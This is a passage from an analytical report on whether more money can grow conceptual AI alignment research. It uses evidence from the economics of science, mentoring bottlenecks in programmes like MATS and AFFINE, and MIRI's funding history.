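The claim that most grantees find paid work within a year was a guess about the whole programme, and most of the people it covered weren't theorists. Someone who wants to test language models can apply to dozens of organisations. Agent foundations organisations employ about thirteen people in total, so at exit rates between 10% and 25% they would have one to three vacancies a year, plus any new posts. Resolution's planned hires help, but experienced people will get the first of those jobs. If 1% of the 2,000 or more people finishing safety fellowships in 2026 want to work on agent foundations, at least 20 people would be competing for a handful of jobs.

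Most of the 20 would need another grant, a university post or a job running experiments. The funder could reasonably count a job running experiments as a success, since the grantee would have a paid position in AI safety. But that grantee would have left conceptual research, so a programme could place nearly all of its grantees even if hardly any of its theorists found work doing theory.

Funding training without funding jobs can leave researchers without permanent positions, as happened in American science. According to Romer, universities in the early 1980s employed about 17,000 scientists and engineers who had received a doctorate within the previous three years, and half had faculty jobs. By 1995 there were 23,000, but still only about 8,500 had faculty jobs. The whole increase was in postdoctoral and similar positions. In the life sciences, the share of people without a permanent full-time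 job in science five or six years after their doctorate rose from 11% in 1973 to 39% in 1995. Romer attributes this to growing support for university research, which relies on doctoral students. AI safety fellowships could have the same effect on conceptual alignment research if they expand faster than the number of jobs in the field.

The best-paid alternative for many theorists is an AI company. Funders don't have to match its salary, because scientists accept less money for work they like. Romer cites research by Scott Stern that found people with doctorates would take substantial pay cuts to keep doing science, but the size of the gap still matters. Suppose a mathematician would give up 40% of their pay to work on agent foundations. If a company offers $150,000, a nonprofit can hire them for $90,000, and the LTFF's usual stipend of about $100,000 is enough. If the company's offer rises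 to $400,000, the same 40% cut leaves $240,000, and the stipend is no longer enough.

These salaries are invented, but company pay does pose a problem for both positions. Funders can fairly say they didn't set the market salary for mathematicians who can program. Their critics can answer that a funder expecting to give away about a billion dollars in a year can afford $240,000 for a researcher it wants.

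### How little it can take to keep a scientist

The critics' best evidence comes from the collapse of Soviet science. When the Soviet Union ended in 1991, public research money almost disappeared, and some scientists went unpaid for periods. In 1993 a foundation set up by the financier George Soros offered $500, about a year's salary, to basic scientists who had published at least three articles in approved journals since 1988. Applicants had to have a low income and promise to spend most of the year on research, but nobody checked afterwards whether they had.

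Ganguli (2017), in *Saving Soviet Science*, used the three-article rule to estimate the effect of the grants. For example, two physicists in the same city might each have published two articles in 1992 and one several years earlier, the first physicist in 1988 and the second in 1987. Only the first qualified for a grant. There is little reason to expect their careers to differ otherwise, so a difference after 1993 is probably due to the grant.

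Many eligible scientists never applied, and the surviving records are imperfect, so in the working-paper version, Ganguli (2011), meeting the eligibility cutoff raised the chance of having a grant by only 15 percentage points. Scientists just over the cutoff published about 0.4 more articles between 1994 and 1997 than those just under it. Dividing 0.4 by 0.15 gives roughly 2.6 extra articles for each person who got a grant because they met the cutoff. A fuller statistical model gives an estimate of 4.8 extra articles for 1994 to 2002, compared with 3.5 articles for scientists who just missed the cutoff.

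The grant's effect on staying in science is more relevant here. About half of those who just missed the grant were still publishing between 1998 and 2002, and the grant raised that share by an estimated 40 percentage points. This estimate involves dividing by 0.15, which magnifies any error in the data nearly seven times, so the true effect could be much smaller, though it would still be large for a $500 payment.

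In Moscow, where other jobs paid better and scientists had more sources of funding, Ganguli found that the grants had no effect on whether scientists stayed in science. The whole effect came from the rest of the former Soviet Union. A theorist living off savings after a grant runs out may be like a physicist in a provincial institute in 1993. But a year's stipend might make no difference to a theorist with an offer from an AI company, who is more like a physicist in Moscow.

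Ganguli concludes that research money has high returns when it is low relative to the stock of human capital. The Soviet Union had trained an enormous number of scientists and then stopped paying them. Scientists near the cutoff had published their first articles about 17 years before the grants, so the study is evidence about keeping established researchers, not producing new ones. Its conclusion fits the conceptual researchers whose funding stopped in 2023 or whose team at MIRI ended in 2024. It applies to the field as a whole only if there are many more capable people than salaries, which is disputed.

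### People who narrowly miss a grant

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) examines what happens to grant applicants after a rejection. The Netherlands' research council ranks proposals from people with recent doctorates and gives early-career grants of €250,000 to everyone above a line. The study compares applicants ranked just above the line with those ranked just below it, whose scores were nearly identical.

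| | Just missed the grant | Just won it |
|---|---|---|
| Later applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Later won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Over the next eight years, the narrow winners also received about €180,000 more research funding than the narrow losers, excluding the first grant. The losers entered the competition less often, though they were no more likely to have left academia or the country.

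Part of the gap between winners and losers comes from losers applying less often. Among those who applied again, about 25% of the losers succeeded (10 out of 40) and about 44% of the winners (26 out of 59). If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15% of them would have won a mid-career grant instead of 10%, which would close a bit under a third of the gap. The missing applications would account for about half of the gap if they had succeeded at the winners' rate. The rest comes from winners doing better once they apply, perhaps because the earlier grant impresses reviewers or because it gave the winners time to write a stronger proposal.

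This is good evidence for the critics' view that funders help shape the applicant pool they later complain about. The effect would matter in a field this small. If ten theorists narrowly miss a grant each year and react as the Dutch scientists did, about two fewer will apply next time, which is half of the annual intake in the smaller version of the stock model. Theorists might react differently, because most of the Dutch scientists who missed out had universities to go back to. An independent researcher with no salary may give up sooner, or may reapply for lack of other options.

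Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which would cost almost nothing. A theorist who scored 2.4 when the bar was 2.5 has a good reason to try again, but can't know that from a standard rejection. The LTFF did worse in 2023, when some applicants above its normal bar waited months without knowing their proposals were on hold.

The study also found that winning €250,000 didn't measurably improve the winners' research. They had no more publications or citations than applicants who narrowly missed out. The Dutch grants affected whose scientific careers advanced without clearly increasing the amount of research, while much smaller grants more than doubled output in the former Soviet Union. The most likely reason is that Dutch scientists who missed out had other support and Soviet scientists had very little. If so, a grant to a professor who does some decision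 theory probably adds less research than the same grant to an independent theorist whose money is about to run out.

### When more money raises pay

Funders who doubt that a bigger budget would help have economic evidence of their own. Romer starts from an identity. If research spending E goes entirely on researchers, then

E = N × w

where N is the number of researchers and w is their average pay. When N can't change, a rise in E can only raise w. Every organisation that receives a grant may believe that it has hired more researchers, but each of them came from somewhere else.

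Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used American pay data to find that much of any increase in federal research spending went into higher wages. Romer reports the estimates for the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984, when federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of the economy. By these estimates, the increase raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, got no such rise, according to *rerouting the pork barrel*, a journalist's account of the research. A general boom in engineers' pay is therefore unlikely to explain the raises.

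If spending on physicists also rose by 11%, the amount of physics research it bought rose by only about 4.5% (1.11 ÷ 1.062), and more than half of the increase went to higher pay. This estimate is rough because the 11% covers all federal research. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30 to 50% too high.

Employers without government money also suffered, because they had to pay more for the same people. Goolsbee's example is a computer manufacturer that gets no federal support but has to compete for electrical engineers. In AI the roles are partly reversed, because companies do most of the spending and have pushed up the salary a nonprofit must pay to hire a theorist.

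I don't expect a fixed national supply of researchers to limit a field of a few dozen people. The United States couldn't quickly double its number of physicists, because that would have taken tens of thousands of people whom nobody had trained. Doubling a field of 40 theorists takes 40 people, and there are far more mathematicians than that. This year, though, the number of people who already know agent foundations well is nearly fixed. If several rich funders want the same thirteen people, most of the money will go into raising their pay.

 

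Higher pay can't add trained scientists right away, but it isn't necessarily wasted, because it can draw in students who expect it to last. The defence build-up lasted four years, about as long as the shortest doctorates, so Goolsbee's figures for it can't include many people who took up physics because of it. Ganguli cites work from the 1970s by Richard Freeman, who found that the number of American physics students responded strongly to changes in physicists' pay.

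Romer was less confident that this happens by itself. The number of American computer science degrees rose in the mid-1980s but was back to about its early-1980s level by the mid-1990s, even though personal computers had created a huge demand for programmers. Romer blamed universities, which had fixed numbers of staff in each subject and little reason to welcome a rush of science students. In second-level courses at 21 selective universities, 54% of mathematics students got an A or a B, compared with 85% in English.

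Romer therefore wanted governments to subsidise the supply of scientists directly. One proposal was a fellowship of $20,000 a year for three years of graduate study, which students could use at any programme. The government would promise it to randomly selected high-school students who had passed an advanced calculus exam, before they chose a degree. Comparing them with the students who weren't selected would show how many additional scientists the promise had produced. A funder could run a similar experiment for alignment theory by promising several years of support to randomly chosen mathematics students who said they were interested in alignment.

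Computer science is a precedent for creating a field this way. Romer credits government policy with making it an academic discipline in the 1960s, and thought the full benefits were still emerging 40 years later. This supports the critics, but computer science had customers and machines to work with from the start, and benefits that take 40 years may come too late if superintelligence is close.

### The price of a new topic

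The faster way to get more theorists is to persuade established scientists to change subject. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates what this costs, using data from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. The institutes sometimes set money aside for a topic and invite applications. Myers measured how closely each invitation resembled each scientist's earlier papers, and how much the resemblance and the money affected the decision to apply.

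Similarity to a scientist's usual work mattered far more. Moving a scientist one standard deviation away from that work took a fourfold increase in expected funding. The abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the figure as an extra $1 million a year. A move of one standard deviation would look small to most outsiders. In an example from Myers's appendix, a team has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A closely related next project would be a dengue vaccine in monkeys, and a project one standard deviation further away would be a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV.

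Paying theorists to change subject probably costs less than paying medical researchers to do so. Medical researchers may need new equipment, and a single piece often costs more than $100,000, while a mathematician has no laboratory to replace. But the mathematician still gives up specialised knowledge, and perhaps a question they care about. If each further step also cost four times as much, two steps would cost sixteen times as much, and the Alignment Project's average grant of £450,000 would become about £7 million. That is more than the $5 million Colbourn suggested offering to people like Terence Tao. Myers didn't study jumps of this kind, so this calculation only illustrates how fast the cost could rise.

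These results help to explain why the Alignment Project attracted economists and complexity theorists with fairly ordinary grants: its questions were close to their existing work. The same approach might draw logicians and decision theorists to agent foundations, which is already close to their subjects. Announcing a large sum for research on the nature of goals and waiting for outsiders to apply would work less well.

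Paying people to move can still be worthwhile. Myers found that the scientists who pursued the targeted grants seemed to be more productive, perhaps by enough to outweigh the extra cost. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of the research, stresses how expensive it is to redirect scientists once their careers have begun. But a student who hasn't yet chosen a thesis topic has much less to give up, so a funder willing to wait six years could probably recruit a theorist for far less than one who needs the work next year.

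## Why mentors limit how fast researchers can be trained

A mathematics student who chooses agent foundations needs someone to learn it from, and the organisations in that area employ about thirteen people. If each of them can teach only a couple of newcomers at a time, more funding won't speed up training much. Most of the evidence that mentors are scarce concerns AI safety in general. The evidence for conceptual research is mainly the testimony of a few experienced people, who tend to agree that mentors are scarce but disagree about how much a newcomer can do with little mentoring.

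### What newcomers can't get from reading

Conceptual alignment research has no textbook that teaches most of the field. A physics student can learn most of mechanics from one because physicists agree on the results and on which exercises are worth doing. In conceptual alignment, the results are scattered across papers and forum posts, and researchers disagree about which of them matter. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, a guide for newcomers, warns that there is no standard way of doing the work.

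Papers and posts also tend to leave out why researchers asked the question in the first place. Someone who reads about the program choosing between five and ten dollars might invent a rule that stops it from finding the harmful proof, and consider the problem solved. But researchers care about the example because it lacks a definition of what would happen if the program did otherwise, and the new rule may not supply one. Without a mentor to explain this, which could take ten minutes, the newcomer might spend months refining the rule.

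In a forum discussion, one researcher who had received early-career grants recalled spending too long searching for new ideas while misunderstanding what requirements a solution would have to meet. They also said that whenever they tried to use earlier research, they found they hadn't understood it deeply enough. Another participant thought that most people who study existing agent foundations work miss many of its deeper lessons, and that it helps to keep asking why a question seemed central and what an answer would make possible.

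Johannes Mayer, who has tried to teach alignment research, wrote in a comment on AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), a funding proposal for a seminar, that his students rarely made a serious attempt at the hard problems. Some drifted to easier questions that didn't matter much, and others studied linear algebra, which is hard work but has a clear path. A mentor has to know the problem to notice that a student is avoiding it.

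The alignment researcher Rohin Shah thought that, with good mentorship, most people who could get into any machine learning doctorate would be worth an LTFF grant, as would about as many other people. But in Shah's view, mentors had little time and gave it to the strongest people, so the rest weren't worth funding. Shah was discussing AI safety in general, where mentors often have ideas ready for someone else to carry out, and conceptual researchers probably have fewer such ideas. Still, whether an applicant is worth funding can depend on whether a mentor is free, so funders may mistake a shortage of mentors for a shortage of strong applicants.

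Not every mentor helps with conceptual work. *If you don't feel deeply confused about AGI risk* criticizes fellowships for lasting only 8 to 12 weeks and mostly pairing people with mentors who already have an agenda, which leaves no time to examine that agenda's assumptions. Lucius Bushnaq, commenting on the same proposal as Mayer, often had the impression that MATS graduates hadn't heard even the basic case for why alignment might be hard. So the many mentors who supervise experiments may do little to increase the number of theorists.

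### Students who lost their professors

A teacher's effect is hard to measure because good teachers attract good students, who might have done well anyway. *Quality matters* (Waldinger, 2010) avoids this problem by studying mathematics in Nazi Germany. Between 1933 and 1934 the Nazis dismissed about 18% of the country's mathematics professors, including some of the most eminent, according to *A lesson from history* (Times Higher Education, 2010). The dismissals were not based on how promising the doctoral students were. So if students in departments that lost eminent mathematicians later did worse than students elsewhere, losing those teachers is the likely reason.

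Waldinger estimated that raising the quality of a student's professors by one standard deviation increased the student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, of becoming a full professor by 10 points, and of ever being cited by 16 points.

Students of highly cited professors suffered most. According to the UCLA Faculty Association's *Quality matters* (2010), Waldinger also ruled out the explanation that the remaining professors had more students each. Times Higher Education reported that he favoured large groups for doctoral supervision. If that carries over to alignment, a field with few good mentors should give them more students before it recruits weaker mentors.

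The evidence from German mathematics may not fully apply to agent foundations. German mathematicians had textbooks and an agreed standard of proof, so a student with a busy supervisor could learn a lot alone. A student of agent foundations depends more on conversation, which probably makes the mentor's quality matter more and also limits how many students one mentor can take. The German students also lost their teachers abruptly, which may itself have harmed them. Still, this is the best causal evidence on the question, and mathematics is close to agent foundations.

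### Ten mentors, two more each year

Suppose a field has 10 mentors who each take 2 trainees a year, and 1 trainee in 10 becomes able to mentor others. The field then trains 20 people a year and gains 2 mentors from them. At $100,000 per trainee, this costs $2 million. A funder with $10 million could pay another 80 trainees, but they would have no mentors.

With M mentors, k trainees for each, and a share p of trainees who become mentors,

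new mentors per year = M × k × p

The budget doesn't appear in the formula, so money helps only if it changes one of the three numbers. A share x of mentors also leaves each year, so their number grows at a rate of kp − x. The table starts with 10 mentors and assumes new ones begin teaching the following year.

| Trainees per mentor | Share who become mentors | Mentors leaving each year | New mentors in the first year | Mentors after five years |
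|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | None | 2 | 25 |
| 2 | 20% | None | 4 | 54 |
| 4 | 5% | None | 2 | 25 |
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 10% | 25% | 2 | 8 |

If a quarter of mentors leave each year, the number of mentors falls even though they are training new researchers. Doubling the number of trainees doesn't help if each one then learns half as well.

The table probably overstates how fast the number of mentors can grow. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who researched alignment at MIRI for about seven years, thinks that learning to approach the central problems probably takes several years, with little feedback. If nobody leaves the field but people who start training in the first year can't mentor until the fifth, there are 14 mentors after five years instead of 25.

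A few figures from MATS are roughly in line with the assumption of one in ten. MATS reports that mentors in its winter 2023–24 programme thought 16% of the scholars they evaluated could found a new AI safety organisation within a year. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites a MATS figure that 10% of alumni from before 2025 did found one. MATS had 63 scholars and 20 mentors that winter, so the assumption of two trainees per mentor is slightly low by comparison.

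However, most of those scholars were doing experiments, and founding an organisation doesn't show that someone can teach theory. MATS also selects people who are nearly ready. It wrote in 2024 that choosing applicants who were 90% of the way there was more reliable than training even a very fast learner from scratch. The share is probably well below one in ten for mathematicians who have never thought about alignment.

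### Shortages at employers, spare mentors at MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across AI safety and concluded that organisations lacked senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. Even with money available, each senior researcher could mentor only a few people before quality dropped, and an organisation that grew too fast risked overwhelming the senior researchers it had.

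Employers responded by hiring only people who needed hardly any supervision. They relied mostly on having worked with a candidate, or on a recommendation from someone they trusted, because a bad hire would take up time they didn't have. Several found three-month fellowship projects too short to show whether someone could work well without close supervision. A newcomer therefore needs a mentor to become independent, and usually needs a known researcher to vouch for them to get hired.

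MATS describes the study as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. It covers technical safety and some policy work, with no separate finding about conceptual research. MATS also runs a mentoring programme and was raising money for it at the time, so it stood to benefit from the conclusion, though the interviewees may still be right.

However, MATS had far more offers of mentoring than places for its winter 2024–25 programme. The 87 people who applied to be mentors asked for 223 scholars in total, and MATS expected to take 80. Part of the reason may be that advising a fellow for a few months takes much less time than supervising an employee for years. Some of the applicants may also not have been very good mentors. But for AI safety as a whole, these figures suggest that money for more places would have bought more mentoring.

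In 2024 Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote that agent foundations seemed especially short of good mentors, and he invited experienced researchers to get in touch. MATS had already supported Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda and one of John Wentworth's theoretical projects, so Kidd knew the area and had places to offer.

### The people nobody was hiring in 2024

MATS had done 31 interviews for a similar study in the winter and spring of 2024. Its report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, sorted people into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly, usually on an existing agenda. Amplifiers manage people and projects. Connectors link theory to experiments and sometimes start new lines of research.

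The report lists Paul Christiano as one example of a Connector. Most Connectors can also run experiments, so the type includes more than conceptual researchers, but people with new conceptual agendas would mostly be Connectors.

Most organisations wanted Iterators, nearly all expected to benefit from Amplifiers as they grew, and few wanted Connectors. Most small organisations had formed around one Connector's idea and needed people to carry it out. Funders of independent researchers told MATS that they saw plenty of talented applicants, but wanted more proposals on a few established directions and fewer speculative new agendas. So many MATS applicants aspired to be Connectors that MATS suspected the field was attracting too many inexperienced ones. One interviewee said that many people's big ideas weren't very good.

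A commenter objected that asking organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants, since the answer will be one or none however much the economy needs new companies. MATS replied that it had deliberately said little about the need for people to found new organisations. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Kidd acknowledged that Connectors could have an outsized effect on the field, although few employers wanted them and they often took years to develop.

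According to the report, Connectors develop slowly because they learn mainly by discussing alignment with many experienced people, who are busy and often work in places that outsiders can't easily enter. Most interviewees who had a view thought that identifying good Connectors also took long conversations with several experts, usually over weeks. So in 2024 the field had too little expert time to find out which of the many people who wanted to start new research directions were able to.

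Demand may be changing. In the 2025 interviews, most technical organisations still preferred Iterators but expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments. Teichman told a reader that MATS hadn't formally checked how well the 2024 report had held up.

### Would long stipends work without much mentoring?

The 2024 report was originally titled "Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety". Benson-Tilsen objected that the report treated what employers wanted to hire as if it were what the world needed to solve alignment. MATS changed the title and added to a footnote that it saw few opportunities for people doing theoretical research outside the current approach to AI.

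Benson-Tilsen had done this research and shared the critics' position, and the larger complaint was about money. Benson-Tilsen assumed that a bright young person who wanted to think about alignment from scratch for three years would find it very hard to get a year's salary with a review at the end. Because nobody seemed to fund this, few people tried it, and so few were waiting for funding.

Kidd thought the proposal sounded a lot like an exploratory doctorate, which can provide several years of pay and a lot of freedom, and offered to consider funding some. Benson-Tilsen doubted that many professors would allow that freedom. Benson-Tilsen was at least slightly familiar with the work of about a dozen professors on one fellowship's list, and expected only one or two of them to be happy with genuinely open-ended research. Another critic added that doctoral students have to publish, which pushes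 them towards small results.

Kidd's main doubt was whether it was right to pay talented young researchers for one to three years, no questions asked, if they lacked mentors and useful feedback. Kidd had this doubt even if there were much more money and every other need were met. Benson-Tilsen, however, proposed that established alignment researchers judge whether each person was becoming resourceful, could both produce and discard ideas, and kept facing the hard parts. Recipients wouldn't have to find a new approach in that time.

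The disagreement depends a lot on how much less people learn when mentors see them only occasionally. In the earlier example of ten mentors, occasional conversations could let each mentor follow five newcomers a year instead of two.

| Arrangement | Newcomers a year | Stipends | Success rate needed for two new mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close mentoring | 20 | $2 million | 10% |
| Occasional mentoring | 50 | $5 million | 4% |
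| No mentoring | 100 | $10 million | 2% |

Occasional mentoring costs $3 million more than close mentoring and adds as many mentors if 4% of newcomers succeed. If 6% succeed, it adds three mentors. In this example, money can replace some of the mentors' time, as long as people who get less of it don't do too much worse. With no mentoring and a 1% success rate, each new mentor would cost $10 million, ten times as much as with close mentoring. Nobody knows the real rates, and Kidd and Benson-Tilsen would probably guess differently.

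### A month in the Czech countryside

The AFFINE seminar tried to get round the shortage by having newcomers teach each other. It ran from 28 April to 28 May 2026 in a chateau at Hostačov, with thirty participants. Most had some scientific or technical background, and they varied in how much they knew about alignment. Its creator, Mateusz Bagiński, had been a PIBBSS fellow in 2024 with Benson-Tilsen as mentor, so at least one trainee went from having a mentor to organising the training of thirty people in about two years. (Benson-Tilsen recommended funding the seminar, which is worth knowing when weighing the recommendation.)

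The organisers asked for $179,520 to prepare and run the month, about $6,000 per participant, and a private funder covered it. They also wanted to keep the ten or so most promising people for another eleven months. A bare version of the whole plan would have cost about $240,000, and the full version $1,616,120. In the full version, the extra eleven months would have cost roughly $144,000 a person. Benson-Tilsen urged donors to fund at least the bare version, because what people learned in a month might largely be wasted without longer support. After the seminar, the organisers still hoped to start a longer fellowship.

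According to AFFINE's *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)*, the seminar was to have only two full-time mentors on site, one for every fifteen participants. Others, including Abram Demski, visited or spoke remotely. Participants picked a topic, read about it, discussed it, then taught it to someone else, usually one to one. An app let them mark the topics they could explain so that others could book a session. The organisers said from the start that they did not expect new research.

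Mayer, who later became a mentor, had objected beforehand that the organisers had no model of which skills make someone good at alignment research, or of how to teach them. Bagiński replied that the organisers knew about those skills and would try to teach them, but didn't expect most participants to acquire them. Richard Ngo, who also became a mentor, worried that choosing people who fit smoothly into a team might exclude some of the best scientists. Ngo also thought it was more useful to show newcomers why alignment is interesting than to persuade them that it is hard.

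The organisers were pleased with the result but acknowledged problems. Participants still thought they would be judged on their output, and kept trying to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. One participant recalled a compulsory session halfway through where the organisers told everyone to stop focusing on legible results. The organisers thought they finally fixed this by saying plainly that the aim was ambitious theory and that nobody should try anything they could finish in a month. They also believed that participants learned mostly from each other, so they wanted to schedule fewer sessions next time.

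Participants gave AFFINE 9.1 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it, and rated its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6. These ratings show that people liked it, but they are weak evidence that it produces theorists, since MATS's winter 2023–24 scholars gave their very different programme 9.2. The organisers cautioned against reading too much into the numbers, and admitted that they couldn't measure the free thinking they most wanted to encourage. It will take years to find out whether any of the thirty participants can do good conceptual research, let alone teach it.

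Money constrained AFFINE's organisers. After the first seminar, they had a second scheduled for January and asked donors to pay the core team of three the minimum wage for two months while they prepared it. Resolution launched with its $160 million grant that same summer.

### What it costs to buy a mentor's time

Donors can buy some mentoring time. They can pay the AFFINE team properly, pay an independent theorist to teach for part of the year, or cover a programme's travel and rent. They can also pay someone to write up the reasons behind old research questions, so that mentors don't have to explain them to each newcomer.

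Money can also pay for help with the parts of mentoring that don't need a theorist. Research managers meet researchers regularly, help them plan and keep projects moving. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, which widens the pool of candidates. But it lists research managers among the hardest people to find, and 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, based on a conversation with Kidd, also says they are hard to hire. A manager can notice that a student has been stuck for three weeks, but only someone who understands the problem can judge whether the student's definition of a goal is any good.

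Mentoring takes time from the mentors' own research. If each mentor has two trainees and spends five hours a week on each, ten mentors give up 100 hours a week, the work of two and a half full-time researchers. A year of this teaching produces two people who can do research and mentor others. If they are ready at the start of the fifth year, they will have made up for the lost work early in the sixth. Trainees who never become mentors may also do useful research, and some help their mentors while they learn, so the net loss of research is probably smaller. But someone who expects superintelligence in three years would reasonably tell all ten mentors to stop teaching and do research instead.

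A large grant can even reduce teaching. Demski and Kaarel Hänni both mentored at AFFINE and are now at Resolution, which isn't yet hiring people who need a lot of mentorship. They may still teach elsewhere, but a funder who wants them to train newcomers has to offer something better than doing their own research with good colleagues and a good salary.

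## What came of earlier attempts to buy conceptual research

Donors have funded conceptual alignment research for more than ten years. Once MIRI had the money, it hired almost as many researchers as it wanted, but it later gave up on the main project it had been hiring for. Refine, a three-month incubator, produced none of the radically new agendas its founder wanted. Grants to newcomers have led to little that anyone cites as a success. These results are discouraging, but the attempts were small or short, and much of the money went to work that was only partly conceptual.

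### MIRI when money was short

MIRI turned to full-time technical research in 2013, mostly on agent foundations. It took in $1.6 million in 2015 and spent $1.65 million, according to Open Philanthropy's account of its first grant to MIRI. Its executive director, Nate Soares, said he would stop putting extra time into fundraising if MIRI had $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves. That budget would have paid for nine core researchers and four to eight supporting ones. In its fall 2016 fundraiser, MIRI warned that it would probably need new donors to reach even its basic target of $750,000, because a few regular donors were giving less than usual.

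Someone who recruited for MIRI argued in a forum discussion that it made little sense to ask whether the institute was short of money or of talent. If MIRI offered $50,000 a year for a world-class researcher and found nobody, either description would fit. The recruiter said MIRI was then having more trouble finding excellent mathematicians who liked its approach than raising money. But the recruiter also said that with reliable income, MIRI could have found more of them by running seminars at Berkeley and Stanford, hiring recruiters who knew the technical work, and bringing in visiting professors.

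Critics of the funders say much the same thing. MIRI did receive the money, so its next few years were a fair test of that claim.

### What Open Philanthropy paid for

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. Its advisers and several outside academics first reviewed five recent results in agent foundations. With one clear exception, they found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers thought a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce about the same amount in one to three years. They also agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

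Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 instead. It was unsure of its assessment, and it thought the grant might bring more technical people into the field. MIRI called this its largest grant to date and hoped that it and other donations would help double the research team again. Open Philanthropy could easily have afforded the larger grant, and MIRI had plans for the money, so the funding bar was the reason this grant didn't cover hiring those four to six people.

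One of the five results was on logical induction, a way of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It was too new for an outside review in 2016, but the following year a leading machine learning researcher reviewed the work very favourably. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) gives this review as a main reason for raising the funder's yearly support from $500,000 to $1.25 million, though most of the opinions of Open Philanthropy's advisers still left it sceptical.

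Two more grants followed. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019), a committee set the amount of the first by combining its members' judgments. The same committee set the amount of the second in 2020. Good Ventures supplied $6.2 million of it, and Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, supplied the rest.

| Year | Grant | Length | Open Philanthropy's view of the research |
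|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Limited progress, and less promising than other directions |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | Still sceptical, but a better chance that it would prove extremely valuable |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Much the same pros and cons as before |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Much the same pros and cons as before |

The four grants total $14.6 million. By 2020 Open Philanthropy was covering about 60% of MIRI's expected budget, according to MIRI (2020), even though it had never been convinced that the research was worth much. The grants were for general support, so they don't show how much went to agent foundations.

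### Nine researchers in about two years

At the end of 2017, MIRI set out to hire about ten research staff over two years. It told donors in 2018 that it had hired two in the first year. By December 2019 it had hired eight, and a ninth was due to join in February, which would bring the research team to 20. Its budget had grown to around $6 million, nearly four times what it spent in 2015. Most hires and job trials came from free four-and-a-half-day workshops for computer scientists, eight of which MIRI ran in 2019.

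So the recruiter was largely right. With steady funding, MIRI could find about four people a year. The institute's total spending came to roughly $300,000 a year for each member of the research team.

But few of these people seem to have been hired for agent foundations. In 2017 MIRI had started new lines of research alongside that work, which it later described as engineering-heavy. A significant part of the new research was done in the programming language Haskell, and several of the new staff were programmers. The aim was fairly conceptual, since MIRI wanted to find new foundations for AI that would produce systems easier to align than those built with today's kind of machine learning. MIRI kept most of the results private, so outsiders couldn't judge them.

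In late 2019 Soares reported that progress was steady but slower than he had expected, and added that this kind of research often goes years between sizeable results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether MIRI had done the work badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. He and Yudkowsky also thought AI was advancing too quickly for research at this pace to be ready in time. Some staff left, and others stayed to try to rescue the project. The recruiting workshops didn't restart after the pandemic, mainly because MIRI had paid for them to hire for research it was no longer doing.

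Money wasn't MIRI's problem by then. It received about $6.4 million that year, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, and spent just over $7.4 million. Despite the shortfall, it told readers that "our funding situation is good" and held no winter fundraiser.

The 2020 announcement was about scaling back the projects MIRI had started in 2017. People sometimes mistake it for the failure of agent foundations, but MIRI continued that work for another three and a half years. The public work it found most interesting in 2020 was in that area. Scott Garrabrant had developed a new mathematical description of agents that doesn't assume a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel had worked on how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses being considered.

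### More money than research to spend it on

In May 2021, five months after this announcement, an anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave MIRI $15.6 million, the largest donation in its history. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave another $4.4 million. According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of the larger gift each year until 2025.

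A member of MIRI's staff later said in a forum discussion that the institute's top priority was finding people who could come up with promising new ideas for alignment, and that such people seemed to be rare. MIRI would think it crazy not to fund anyone whose ideas had "a shred of hope in them", either by hiring them or by finding them another funder.

This is good evidence that the field is short of researchers, since it comes from an organisation that had money and wanted to spend it on theory. However, MIRI's leaders were unusually strict about what counted as hopeful, and they thought nearly everyone else in the field was making unrealistically optimistic assumptions. The staff member also thought a good way to find a direction would be for hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches, and for much of the field to then move to whichever worked best. That would take a lot of money.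 The two gifts of 2021 would have paid 200 people $100,000 each for one year, if the terms had allowed MIRI to spend them that fast.

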